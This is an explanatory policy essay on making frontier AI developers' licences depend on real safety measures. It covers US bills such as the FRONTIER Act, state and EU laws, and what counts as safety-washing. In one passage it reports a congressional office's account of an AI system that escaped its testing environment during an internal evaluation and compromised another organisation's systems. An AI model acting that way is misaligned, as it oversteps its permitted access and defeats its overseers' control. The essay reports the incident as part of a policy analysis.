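# Making AI companies' licences depend on real safety measures, and the problem of safety-washing

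## What an AI licence is and why safety claims matter to it

An AI licence is legal permission to build, use or release an advanced AI system. A licensing law forbids the activity to anyone without a licence, and a public authority can refuse, suspend or withdraw one. Governments already regulate air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking in roughly this way. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and at least one head of an AI company have proposed licensing the most capable AI models and tying each licence to safety. To get and keep a licence, the developer would have to do or show certain things, which are called licence conditions.

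Much depends on how the authority learns whether a developer has met its licence conditions. Suppose that Company A and Company B both want to release a new model, and they file equally good safety documents. Each promises to test whether its model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon and, if it could, to hold the model back until safeguards work. Company A tests carefully, gets a worrying result and delays the release by three months while its engineers deal with the problem. Company B runs a hurried version of the same tests a week before a launch date that nobody intends to move, and launches on time.

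A regulator that reads only the documents will license both companies. It will also leave A worse off than B, because B signed up customers while A accepted a delay, and next time A's managers may wonder what they gained by waiting. Company B's conduct is safety-washing, which means misleading others into thinking that a product or company is safer, or more committed to safety, than it is. Tying a licence to safety is useful only to the extent that somebody can tell companies like A from companies like B.

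There is some reason to take Company B seriously. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years, and that no external standard had prevented this. ARI campaigns for binding federal rules, so it has a stake in this claim. Also, a company that openly drops a promise is not pretending to keep it. Still, a licence based on such promises would depend on something developers have so far been free to change.

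### How a licence differs from other controls

Registration is the lightest of the alternatives. A developer tells an authority who it is and what it is building, but the authority has no power to refuse. Many schemes combine registration with stricter duties. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the US Federal Select Agent Program, under which most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security risk assessments and admit inspectors. A scheme's name matters less than whether the authority can stop an applicant from going ahead.

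Under voluntary certification, an outside body compares a company's practices with a published standard and issues a certificate if they match. Anderljung and colleagues expected certification to help the industry settle on common practices and to build up the organisations that a stricter regime would later need. They doubted that it would be enough for the most capable models. A company could sell its product without a certificate, or look for a lenient certifier.

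Liability applies after harm, when a court makes the responsible company pay. The prospect of paying may well change Company B's behaviour, provided B expects victims to trace the harm to its model, win in court and collect the money. That expectation is weakest for the largest disasters, where the damage could exceed everything B owns. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) gives a related reason for the interest in licences, which is that some harms from advanced AI could be so severe that rules which apply only afterwards seem unsuitable. A supervisory authority can fine a developer somewhat earlier, since it needs to find only a breach of the rules and not an injury, but the developer has already acted by then.

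In early 2023, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms, and no fine or court order could have recalled the copies. Anderljung and colleagues did not believe that any model released by then posed a severe risk to public safety, so the leak may have done little damage. But if the model had been dangerous, it would have been too late after that week for any regulator to decide whether to allow its release.

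A ban forbids the activity whatever the developer does, so Company A's three months of work would make no difference. A licence also forbids the activity, except for developers who meet its conditions. It is therefore in effect a ban if no developer can meet those conditions, and in effect registration if every applicant who completes the forms receives one.

Legislators also have to choose which activity needs a licence. A deployment licence covers the wide release of a model and resembles the approval a drug maker needs before selling a medicine. A development licence applies earlier, when the developer trains the model. Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing deployment alone might be inadequate for models capable of large-scale harm, partly because thieves can steal a model before its release. They also found precedents for licensing development. In the United States, for example,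 the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate even to test it, and flies it under special restrictions. Smith adds the data centre as a third point of control, and notes that a regulator could also issue a single deployment licence that depends on how safely the developer trained the model.

### What a developer can show a regulator

The proposals concern frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as those that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, whether or not anyone has yet found them. They worded it this way because many of the precautions they wanted have to begin before anybody knows what a model can do. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute, and suggested that regulators might begin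 with models trained using more than some very high threshold of computing power.

Developers and outside testers run model evaluations to find out what a model can do. The tester specifies a dangerous behaviour, such as giving usable help with a weapon, and then tries to draw it out of the model, often by acting as an attacker, which is called red-teaming. Other evaluations measure how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. Observing a dangerous behaviour is strong evidence that the model is capable of it, but not observing it is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have stopped too soon. Company B can therefore get a cleaner record from hurried tests than Company A gets from careful ones, without falsifying anything.

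The methods for evaluating AI models were immature when people first proposed basing licences on them. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wanted evaluations to be more consistent across models, to depend less on the evaluator's judgement, and to give stronger evidence of whether a model had a dangerous capability. At the start of 2024, Smith wrote that the science of evaluation was in its infancy and that even leading developers were discovering new abilities and safety problems in their models after release.

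Developers report on all this in two kinds of document. In a safety framework, a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it promises to do when it finds them. A system card is a report published with a model that describes the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. In the system card for GPT-4, for example, OpenAI assessed the model's dangers by comparison with what people could already do without it. The developer writes both documents, and outsiders see little of the work behind either. Company B could publish a system card that truthfully lists every test named in its framework.

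Some of the most consequential uses of a model may never appear in a public document. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not it also releases the model publicly. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, said that the largest AI companies increasingly use their own systems to run experiments, write code and drive research, and warned that the public does not always see the most advanced ones. It also described an AI system that broke out of its testing environment during an internal evaluation and compromised another organisation's systems. A licence that covered only public release would not have applied to that incident. Anderljung and colleagues similarly wrote in 2023 that small-scale testing and internal use blur the line between developing a model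 and deploying it.

### Where the idea came from

The first model for AI licensing was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. In 2017 *An FDA for Algorithms*, an article by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, proposed a federal agency that would keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, much as the FDA does, and a later survey that put support at 70 percent.

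The comparison with medicines is helpful up to a point. A drug is a fixed substance, and its maker tests it for a stated use. A general-purpose AI model has an open-ended range of uses, and its abilities can grow after release as people find ways to get more out of it. A regulator therefore learns less from a single pre-release trial of a model than from one of a drug, and has to rely more on the developer to keep testing, watch for misuse and act on what it learns. A developer can easily promise to do this, but it is hard for outsiders to observe whether it does.

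The idea of licensing AI reached a much wider audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He suggested a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of companies that failed to meet safety standards. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, also called for a licensing regime that year, emphasising computing power and security against foreign competitors.

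Companies rarely ask the government for permission to operate, and one that does may be acting out of self-interest. Licences cost money to obtain, and a large company can afford them more easily than a new one. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents and suggested subsidies for smaller developers, while Smith warned that overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a handful of companies. A self-interested proposal can still be right, but the self-interest is a reason to look closely at who writes the licence conditions.

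*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, gave the idea its most detailed early treatment. Its more than twenty contributors came from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although being listed did not commit anyone to every claim. The paper sets out three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, with experts from inside and outside the industry; visibility for the regulator, through registration, reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection; and a way to make developers comply, which could range from voluntary certification through fines to licences. The third depends on the other two, since a regulator can hardly refuse a licence for breaching a standard that doesn't exist or for conduct it can't see.

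The paper's contributors were more cautious about licences than its later reputation might suggest. They thought licences were warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They feared that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger, and that a regulator without enough expertise would be captured by the industry it supervised. They proposed that a developer keep its deployment licence for as long as it demonstrated compliance with safety standards. The word "demonstrated" matters because Company B's paperwork is also a demonstration of a kind. The contributors' partial answer was to make scrutiny by external experts one of the standards.

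In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework for AI legislation that proposed an independent oversight body to license developers of advanced models. The framework was only an outline, but it brought licensing into serious discussion in Congress. A few months later, Smith argued that licences should depend on the *verified* execution of evaluations during training, before release and afterwards. Verification would catch a Company B that skipped its tests, but it would do less about a company that faithfully carried out weak ones. Smith therefore also wanted developers to show that their models behaved safely and to fix any problems found in the evaluations.

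By early December 2026 part of this programme was in force, mostly the part concerned with visibility. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, lists their main subjects as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. ARI objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. No statute provides for federal licensing. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) provides for a voluntary framework, and a commentary in Just Security argued that a compulsory one would need authority from Congress. Yet in June the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold another model temporarily. The restriction on Anthropic used export control law, according to *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the newsletter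 Transformer. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the outcome as a de facto licensing system whose framework was still unpublished in October. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier AI bills, including the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release. Congress has passed none of them. Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

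To turn these arrangements into a real licence, a legislature would have to decide what to require of Companies A and B, what conduct counts as pretence, and how outsiders could detect it.

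## What the right to operate can be made to depend on

A legislature that wants Company A to keep its licence and Company B to lose it must decide what the licence attaches to, which could be the company, a model, a training run, or the use of a model inside or outside the company. The conditions could range from filing a form to convincing a sceptical examiner. The legislature must also decide who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is thin, and how the authority can withdraw a licence. These choices interact. Strict conditions do little, for instance, if the authority can act only after proving that a catastrophe is near.

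The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers nearly all of these choices in detail, but it doesn't create a licence for developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. The text is still changing. In August, Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, wanted a committee session on it in September and new wording on how developers contain their models. On 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow. The July text still shows how far a serious bill can go towards a licence without creating one.

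### Company, model or training run

A licence to train a model, use it internally or release it covers one stage of one model's life. A company licence can cover all of these stages, as well as matters that aren't specific to any one model, such as how well the firm guards its research secrets.

The law needs a test for who must hold a licence. Several American proposals use the amount of computation used to train a model, usually setting the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that the law should instead apply to large AI developers, identified by something like their yearly spending on AI research. Their main reason is that training computation is becoming a poor guide to what a system can do. A system's abilities now also depend heavily on the software around the model and on how long the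 model works on a question before answering. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that month.

Computation is also hard to count. Suppose a developer spends 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations on training a model and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ on having an older model write its practice material. The law applies only if the practice material counts, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, yet the model is the same either way. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several similar puzzles, including training runs that crash and restart, and models that keep learning after release. They expected some developers to keep their models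 just under the threshold. Regulators would then have to inspect training records to catch them, a lot of effort that would make nobody safer. The FRONTIER Act settles one puzzle by counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, but its definition does not mention generated practice material.

A spending threshold is also a proxy, and it would miss a small team that found a much cheaper way to train a powerful model or got hold of somebody else's weights. The warning about efficient new methods therefore applies to some extent to spending thresholds as well as computation thresholds. On balance, it still seems better to license the company than the individual model, because total spending is harder to disguise than the operations behind one model, and companies carry out many of the important precautions all year round. But a regulator that finds one dangerous model among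 several safe ones will want to stop that model and leave the rest of the business running. The company can hold the licence while the regulator keeps the power to act against a single model.

The FRONTIER Act comes close to this arrangement. It combines a computation test with financial tests and sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below them.

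| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; report regularly on risks from internal use | The same, with $10,000 a day for failing to register |
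| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Undergo continuing assessment of whether its safety practices are adequate | $1 million per violation per day |

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This protects smaller firms from a gradual expansion of the law, but if somebody found a cheap way to build dangerous models, only Congress could extend the stricter duties to the companies using it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law, sets a lower financial threshold of $100 million spent on training in the past year, along with the same 10²⁶ operations. A developer that spends $200 million a year, all of it on training, would have to publish a framework under ARI's plan. Under the FRONTIER Act, its three-year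 total of $600 million would keep it in the lowest tier, which requires no framework.

Both proposals cover internal deployment. ARI defines deployment to include a developer's own use of its models. The FRONTIER Act requires a framework to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, and the outside assessment also covers internal use. However, the developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to somebody else. A company could therefore use a powerful model in-house for a year without publishing anything specific about it, although it would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks, normally every three months.

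Legislators have also considered controls beyond the AI companies themselves. A Senate bill in the 2023–2024 U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee certain computer chips and rented computing power as well as frontier models.

### Means, management and results

A condition can name the precaution a developer must take, require the developer to manage its own risks, or specify a result. The first kind is a condition on means, such as a rule that developers must test certain models on computers with no outside connection. Subramanyam's push for containment language, which followed an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, could lead to such rules. An inspector can quickly check whether a developer complies, and Company B cannot satisfy the rule with a well-written document. But whoever writes the rule must know the right precaution in advance.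 AI methods change within months, and a developer that obeys an outdated rule may be spending money on the wrong protection.

Most of the FRONTIER Act consists of management duties. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer chooses the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, tests models against them, reviews the results before deployment, uses outside assessors, protects its weights and responds to incidents. This approach draws on developers' knowledge and lets a competent company adapt its methods without waiting for a new regulation. But the developer sets the thresholds, so two companies could each have a threshold, a test and a review and still disagree about which models are dangerous. Company A might treat a model as dangerous once it gives a beginner useful help with one difficult step in making a weapon. Company B might wait until the model can take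 the beginner through the whole process.

China relies heavily on numerical test results. Under interim rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, sets out the tests. The provider compiles a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample that it ought to answer. The 5 percent limit prevents a service from passing the refusal test by refusing everything.

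Chinese regulators wrote these quotas mainly for content such as politically forbidden or discriminatory answers, and the quotas would work badly for catastrophic risks. If a model refuses 95 percent of requests for help with a weapon and each attempt is independent, somebody who asks 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). A provider that compiles its own question bank also has some freedom to make the test easy.

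ARI's blueprint mixes the approaches. Developers would write their own frameworks, but they would have to state their thresholds in terms of a model's behaviour or test results, and explain why their tests are good enough. They would do this for five areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Requiring developers to justify their tests is useful against Company B if somebody competent reads the justification and can reject it.

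### From registration to prior permission

Conditions also vary in strictness. From weakest to strongest, a law can require a developer to register, publish a safety framework, follow that framework, meet an outside standard of adequacy, or obtain permission before it acts.

The registration clause of the FRONTIER Act is worded like a licence but sets no safety conditions. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details, and the clause gives the Under Secretary no ground to reject a complete statement. The fine for operating without one is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a year, for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order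 compliance. Registration is still useful because an authority can't supervise companies it doesn't know about, but Companies A and B would both register without difficulty.

The next step up is publication, which lets customers, journalists and rival developers read what a company has promised and complain if the promise is weak. California relies heavily on it. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, and would have let the state's attorney general sue for damages if they failed to and a disaster followed. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower" and very light-touch, relying on transparency to ensure safety. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety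 and transparency, and notes that it extends whistleblower protection. According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

SB 53 nevertheless requires more than publication. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) summarises the central duty as one to "implement and publish" a framework, so a developer that ignores its published promises breaks the law and can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But no Californian authority can use the statute to refuse a release, and the developer decides how much safety to promise.

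New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 belong in the same part of the scale. New York's penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups the two laws with SB 53 as closely related frontier safety statutes.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors and regulate the people who use AI. ARI called this override controversial in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and its own blueprint would leave states free to legislate above a federal minimum. The disagreement matters for licensing because, under the FRONTIER Act,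 a state could not make up for weak federal conditions with a stricter licence of its own.

The European Union's AI Act holds developers to a standard they do not write themselves. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are strong supervisory powers, but they are not a licensing system, because providers can release a model without the Commission's approval.

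Negotiators in the US Senate are considering something roughly comparable. Stan (2026) describes their draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, drawing on a Reuters report. The draft would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. In mid-September the text was still unpublished, and the negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, put forward a separate outline of six principles for lawmakers and the executive, summarised in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure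 Frontier AI* (2026).

The strongest condition is prior permission. The MONITOR Act is the clearest example among the bills before Congress. China's filing rules also apply before launch, but they address a different set of dangers. Under prior permission, Company B cannot treat its launch date as fixed, because someone outside the company decides whether to delay it. But an office that approved every model with a published framework would add little to existing law except a wait for approval.

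### Following a framework and having an adequate one

A compliance check tests whether a developer follows its own safety framework, while an adequacy check tests whether following it would be enough to keep the danger acceptable. Legislators may be tempted to require only compliance checks, which are cheaper and less contentious. The auditor needs only the company's promises and records, and nobody has to decide how much danger the public should accept.

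The two checks can produce opposite results for the same companies. Suppose Company A's framework promises twelve weeks of testing before every release, while Company B's promises one day. Company A falls behind and releases its model after eleven weeks of testing. Company B tests for exactly one day. A compliance auditor would have to report a deviation at A and none at B. A's managers could avoid another deviation next year by promising ten weeks. If fines or a licence depended on compliance alone, each developer would have a reason to promise only what it could easily deliver, and frameworks would probably get weaker over time.

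A regulator that checks whether a safety framework is adequate also needs to check whether the company follows it, because even an excellent framework protects nobody if the staff ignore it. ARI would similarly have federal examiners both test models and inspect companies. Testing can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and its developer did nothing, and an inspection can show that the company never ran the tests.

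The FRONTIER Act provides for both checks and assigns them to different reviewers. The June discussion draft that preceded it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), put audits and assessments by verification organisations in a single section. Under the July bill, every large developer must hire an independent auditor once a year. The auditor gets access to records, staff and systems, and reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its framework, describing any material departures and the reasons for them. Very large developers must also retain an independent verification organisation to judge whether their frameworks and practices are adequate. The Under Secretary licenses these organisations, and the bill contains no other safety licence.

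The assessors would need a standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of each. This can naturally be read as a comparison of expected values. Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $30 billion of benefits and puts the chance of a $200 billion disaster at 10 percent. The expected loss is $20 billion (0.10 × $200 billion), so the model passes despite the one-in-ten chance of disaster. If the assessor put the chance at 20 percent, the expected loss would be $40 billion and the model would fail.

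This standard has serious weaknesses. Probably no one can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of two, and two honest assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions. The standard permits more danger from a model that seems more valuable, and developers will be inclined to think their models very valuable. Much of the benefit may also go to the company and its customers, while the risk falls on people who have no dealings with either. Unlike a pure safety standard, however, this standard requires assessors to consider what society loses when a useful model stays unreleased.

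Under ARI's blueprint, a framework would instead have to meet the minimum federal requirements in force at the time. A regulator would revise these on a fixed cycle, drawing on industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and could never accept a lower level of safety than it had already set. Company B would then know in advance that one day of testing was too little. The ban on lowering safety could lock in a requirement that later proves pointless, but ARI allows the regulator to relax technical rules as safety science improves, provided that the public's margin of safety does not shrink.

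ARI also argues that the government should never delegate the adequacy judgement, even if it later lets accredited firms check compliance. Comparing a company's conduct with a fixed text is a technical job, but deciding how much testing is enough before a model reaches hundreds of millions of people involves a choice about acceptable risk. Voters can hold a government responsible for that choice more easily than they can a private firm. The argument is persuasive about responsibility, but it doesn't show that the government would judge well. ARI's plan depends on Congress providing the money and hiring powers to attract people who could.

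The FRONTIER Act would also give its new office a lot of work. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, rules for the assessors, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant. A critical post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, covers these tasks and others, such as setting up confidential channels for incident reports. If the minimum requirements were vague, the compliance audit could do little more than check the developer against its own promises.

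The bill is less clear about what happens when an assessor finds a very large developer's practices inadequate. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about the recommended corrections. The assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that would be enough. By day 30 the developer must report the findings and the opinion to the Under Secretary, and publish the assessment with permitted redactions. The fines in this part of the bill apply to a developer that fails to hire an assessor, denies the assessor access, misses a report or misrepresents the facts, but not to one whose practices merely remain inadequate.

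So it seems that Company B, if it were large enough, could receive a damning assessment, publish it on time and keep operating. The Under Secretary must, however, set rules for when corrective action becomes mandatory, and firm rules could close this gap. According to Trahan's office, frameworks would also have to meet the federal minimum requirements, and a developer that fell short could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Publicity might frighten customers and insurers, and an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Even so, the July text would do more to establish whether a company is safe enough than to make its right to operate depend on the result.

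### Who has to prove what

A true licence requires the applicant to show that it meets the conditions, and the authority can refuse if the evidence is inconclusive. Under a blocking power, the developer may go ahead unless the government shows a reason to stop it. The difference is largest when little is known about a model, as is often the case with new ones.

Company B's hurried tests found no sign of danger, mainly because nobody looked for long. If B had to prove its model safe, a competent authority would see how thin this evidence was and require more testing. The same thin evidence would help B if the government had to prove the model dangerous. A blocking power used alone therefore gives developers a reason not to look for dangers in their models, unless the law obliges them to look or lets somebody else do so.

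Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The finding would have to be in writing and give its factual basis. If the developer contested the order at a hearing, the Secretary, not the developer, would have to justify it. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

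The Secretary's power to act would depend largely on how courts read the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a broad reading, a model that could already help a beginner build a weapon presents such a risk today, even if no attacker has tried to use it, so the Secretary could act on worrying test results. A narrower reading would require the harm itself to be close, so the Secretary could act only on signs of an approaching disaster.

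Other parts of the bill would help the government get evidence about the biggest companies. The assessors of very large developers would see unredacted records, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce an earlier finding. The government would know much less about a developer in the lowest tier, which publishes its own reports and has no compulsory auditor. The bill lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident in confidence, but ARI complains that whistleblowers have no channel for reporting violations of the law itself.

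ARI's emergency power would give the government less time to act alone. A senior official could halt development, internal use or release, require specific precautions, or recall a model from service. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in place during an expedited hearing but lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

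ARI expects emergency orders to be rare, because most halts would happen under ordinary rules. Each framework would have to state the conditions under which the developer would stop work on a model or withdraw it. If the developer and the examiners disagreed about whether a precaution was adequate, further development or deployment would halt until they resolved the dispute. That provision would put the burden of proof back on the developer when the evidence is unclear. It would give ARI's plan much of the effect of a licence, except that a developer could begin work without permission.

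A power to block "unsafe" models in the Senate draft could require the government to prove danger, or it could require developers to supply convincing test results first. Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the negotiators, has said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Compulsory testing would give the government evidence on which to base its decisions. Otherwise, a right to challenge each decision in court would favour the developer, which would nearly always know the most about its model.

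### How permission ends

A licence usually runs for a limited period. To renew it, the holder has to submit fresh evidence, and a holder that does nothing loses the right to operate when the licence expires. An emergency order, by contrast, lapses if the government does nothing, and the restriction ends with it.

The orders in the FRONTIER Act are deliberately short. A provisional order rests on a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. Before issuing one, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that. A final order lasts 90 days and can continue only on a fresh finding. If a final order directly followed a provisional one, the government could stop a model for 135 days before it needed that fresh finding. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer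 has met them or the risk has passed. These limits protect developers against an official who wants to keep a model off the market for political reasons. They suit an emergency better than a lasting problem, such as a model whose makers do not know how to make it safe.

The bill requires companies to renew their registration every year and whenever a frontier model changes hands, but renewal only updates the company's details. Congress could turn registration into a licence by making each renewal depend on a recent adequacy assessment with no serious faults outstanding. The assessments would already be arriving at least every six months, so this would add little paperwork, but an unfavourable opinion would then put the company's right to operate in doubt.

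An authority that could only withdraw a company's whole licence might never do it. Hospitals, banks and government departments may rely on the company's models, and cutting all of them off over one failing would do a lot of damage. Companies would know this, so the threat would deter them much less. The FRONTIER Act allows narrower orders, which can apply to particular users, purposes or means of access, or permit a model only while certain safeguards are in place. The Secretary could, for instance, stop public access to a model while letting a vetted group of security researchers keep using it. Orders also continue to apply after a model is modified, and bind the developer's affiliates and successors, so Company B could not escape an order by retraining the model slightly or transferring it to a sister company.

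Fines cover failings that do not justify stopping anything. At $1 million a day, a violation that lasted a year would cost $365 million. That would be more than a fifth of annual revenue for a company that had just entered the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, with revenue averaging about $1.7 billion a year. For a company earning $30 billion a year, it would be little more than 1 percent, and managers might reasonably regard it as a cost of launching on time. The European Union's 3 percent does not have this weakness, because it grows with the company. The American bill raises the maximum fine to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order, and makes it a crime to break one wilfully.

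Both the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint also limit the government. ARI's system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal bodies could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. This appears to rule out improvised restrictions on that ground, like those of 2026. Developers would gain a written test, a hearing and access to a court. If the test proved too narrow, the government would have to go back to Congress before it could stop a model that fell outside the test.

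## What safety-washing is and what it is not

If a regulator refuses Company B a licence because of safety-washing, B's lawyers will ask what the term means. B ran every test it had promised and filed no false documents. The regulator needs a definition that covers B's hurried tests without also covering every company that tries hard and fails, or that has an unfashionable theory of how to make AI safe.

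### How the word came into use

The term "safety-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which means misleadingly presenting a company or product as better for the environment than it is. A 2022 post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, proposed the AI version. The post, *Safetywashing*, begins with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. *Safetywashing* confirms that the preserve and the advertisements exist, but takes the other details from a book unsympathetic to Chevron and warns that they might be misleading.

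The author was mainly worried about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, and expected that as the field attracted more money and attention, people would have more reason to present their projects as "more alignment-friendly than they are". The post's example was a new company that planned to train AI to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The author guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but hadn't spoken to anybody who worked there. The word may be older than the post, since one commenter remembered people in AI ethics using it often in 2018.

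By early 2023 some people were using the word more broadly, to mean misleading others into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a high priority for a company. A company could do this without making any claim about its research, for example by hiring a safety team and introducing it to journalists but giving it no say over launches.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) combined the two ideas. It defines safetywashing as overstating or misrepresenting one's commitment to safety, for example by exaggerating how well a procedure or an evaluation works. An organisation might advertise its dedication to safety while very few of its researchers do work that improves it. The paper adds that a developer can present progress in capabilities as progress in safety. For example, it can advertise a model's improved reasoning as closer agreement with human values by arguing that people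 prefer correct reasoning.

A year later, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a research paper with the same title as the post, used the word only for this last practice, in which "capability improvements are misrepresented as safety advancements". The narrow meaning suited the paper, which measured whether scores on common safety tests simply rise as models become more capable.

Suppose that Company B publishes the results of its hurried tests, arranges a magazine profile of a safety team that its managers ignore, and announces that its new model is safer because it makes fewer factual mistakes, when that improvement comes from the model's size. The broad definition from 2023 and the one in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cover all three actions. The definition that Ren and colleagues used covers only the announcement, which makes it too narrow for a licensing authority.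 It is still a useful warning, because an authority that rewarded fewer mistakes could end up rewarding developers for building bigger models.

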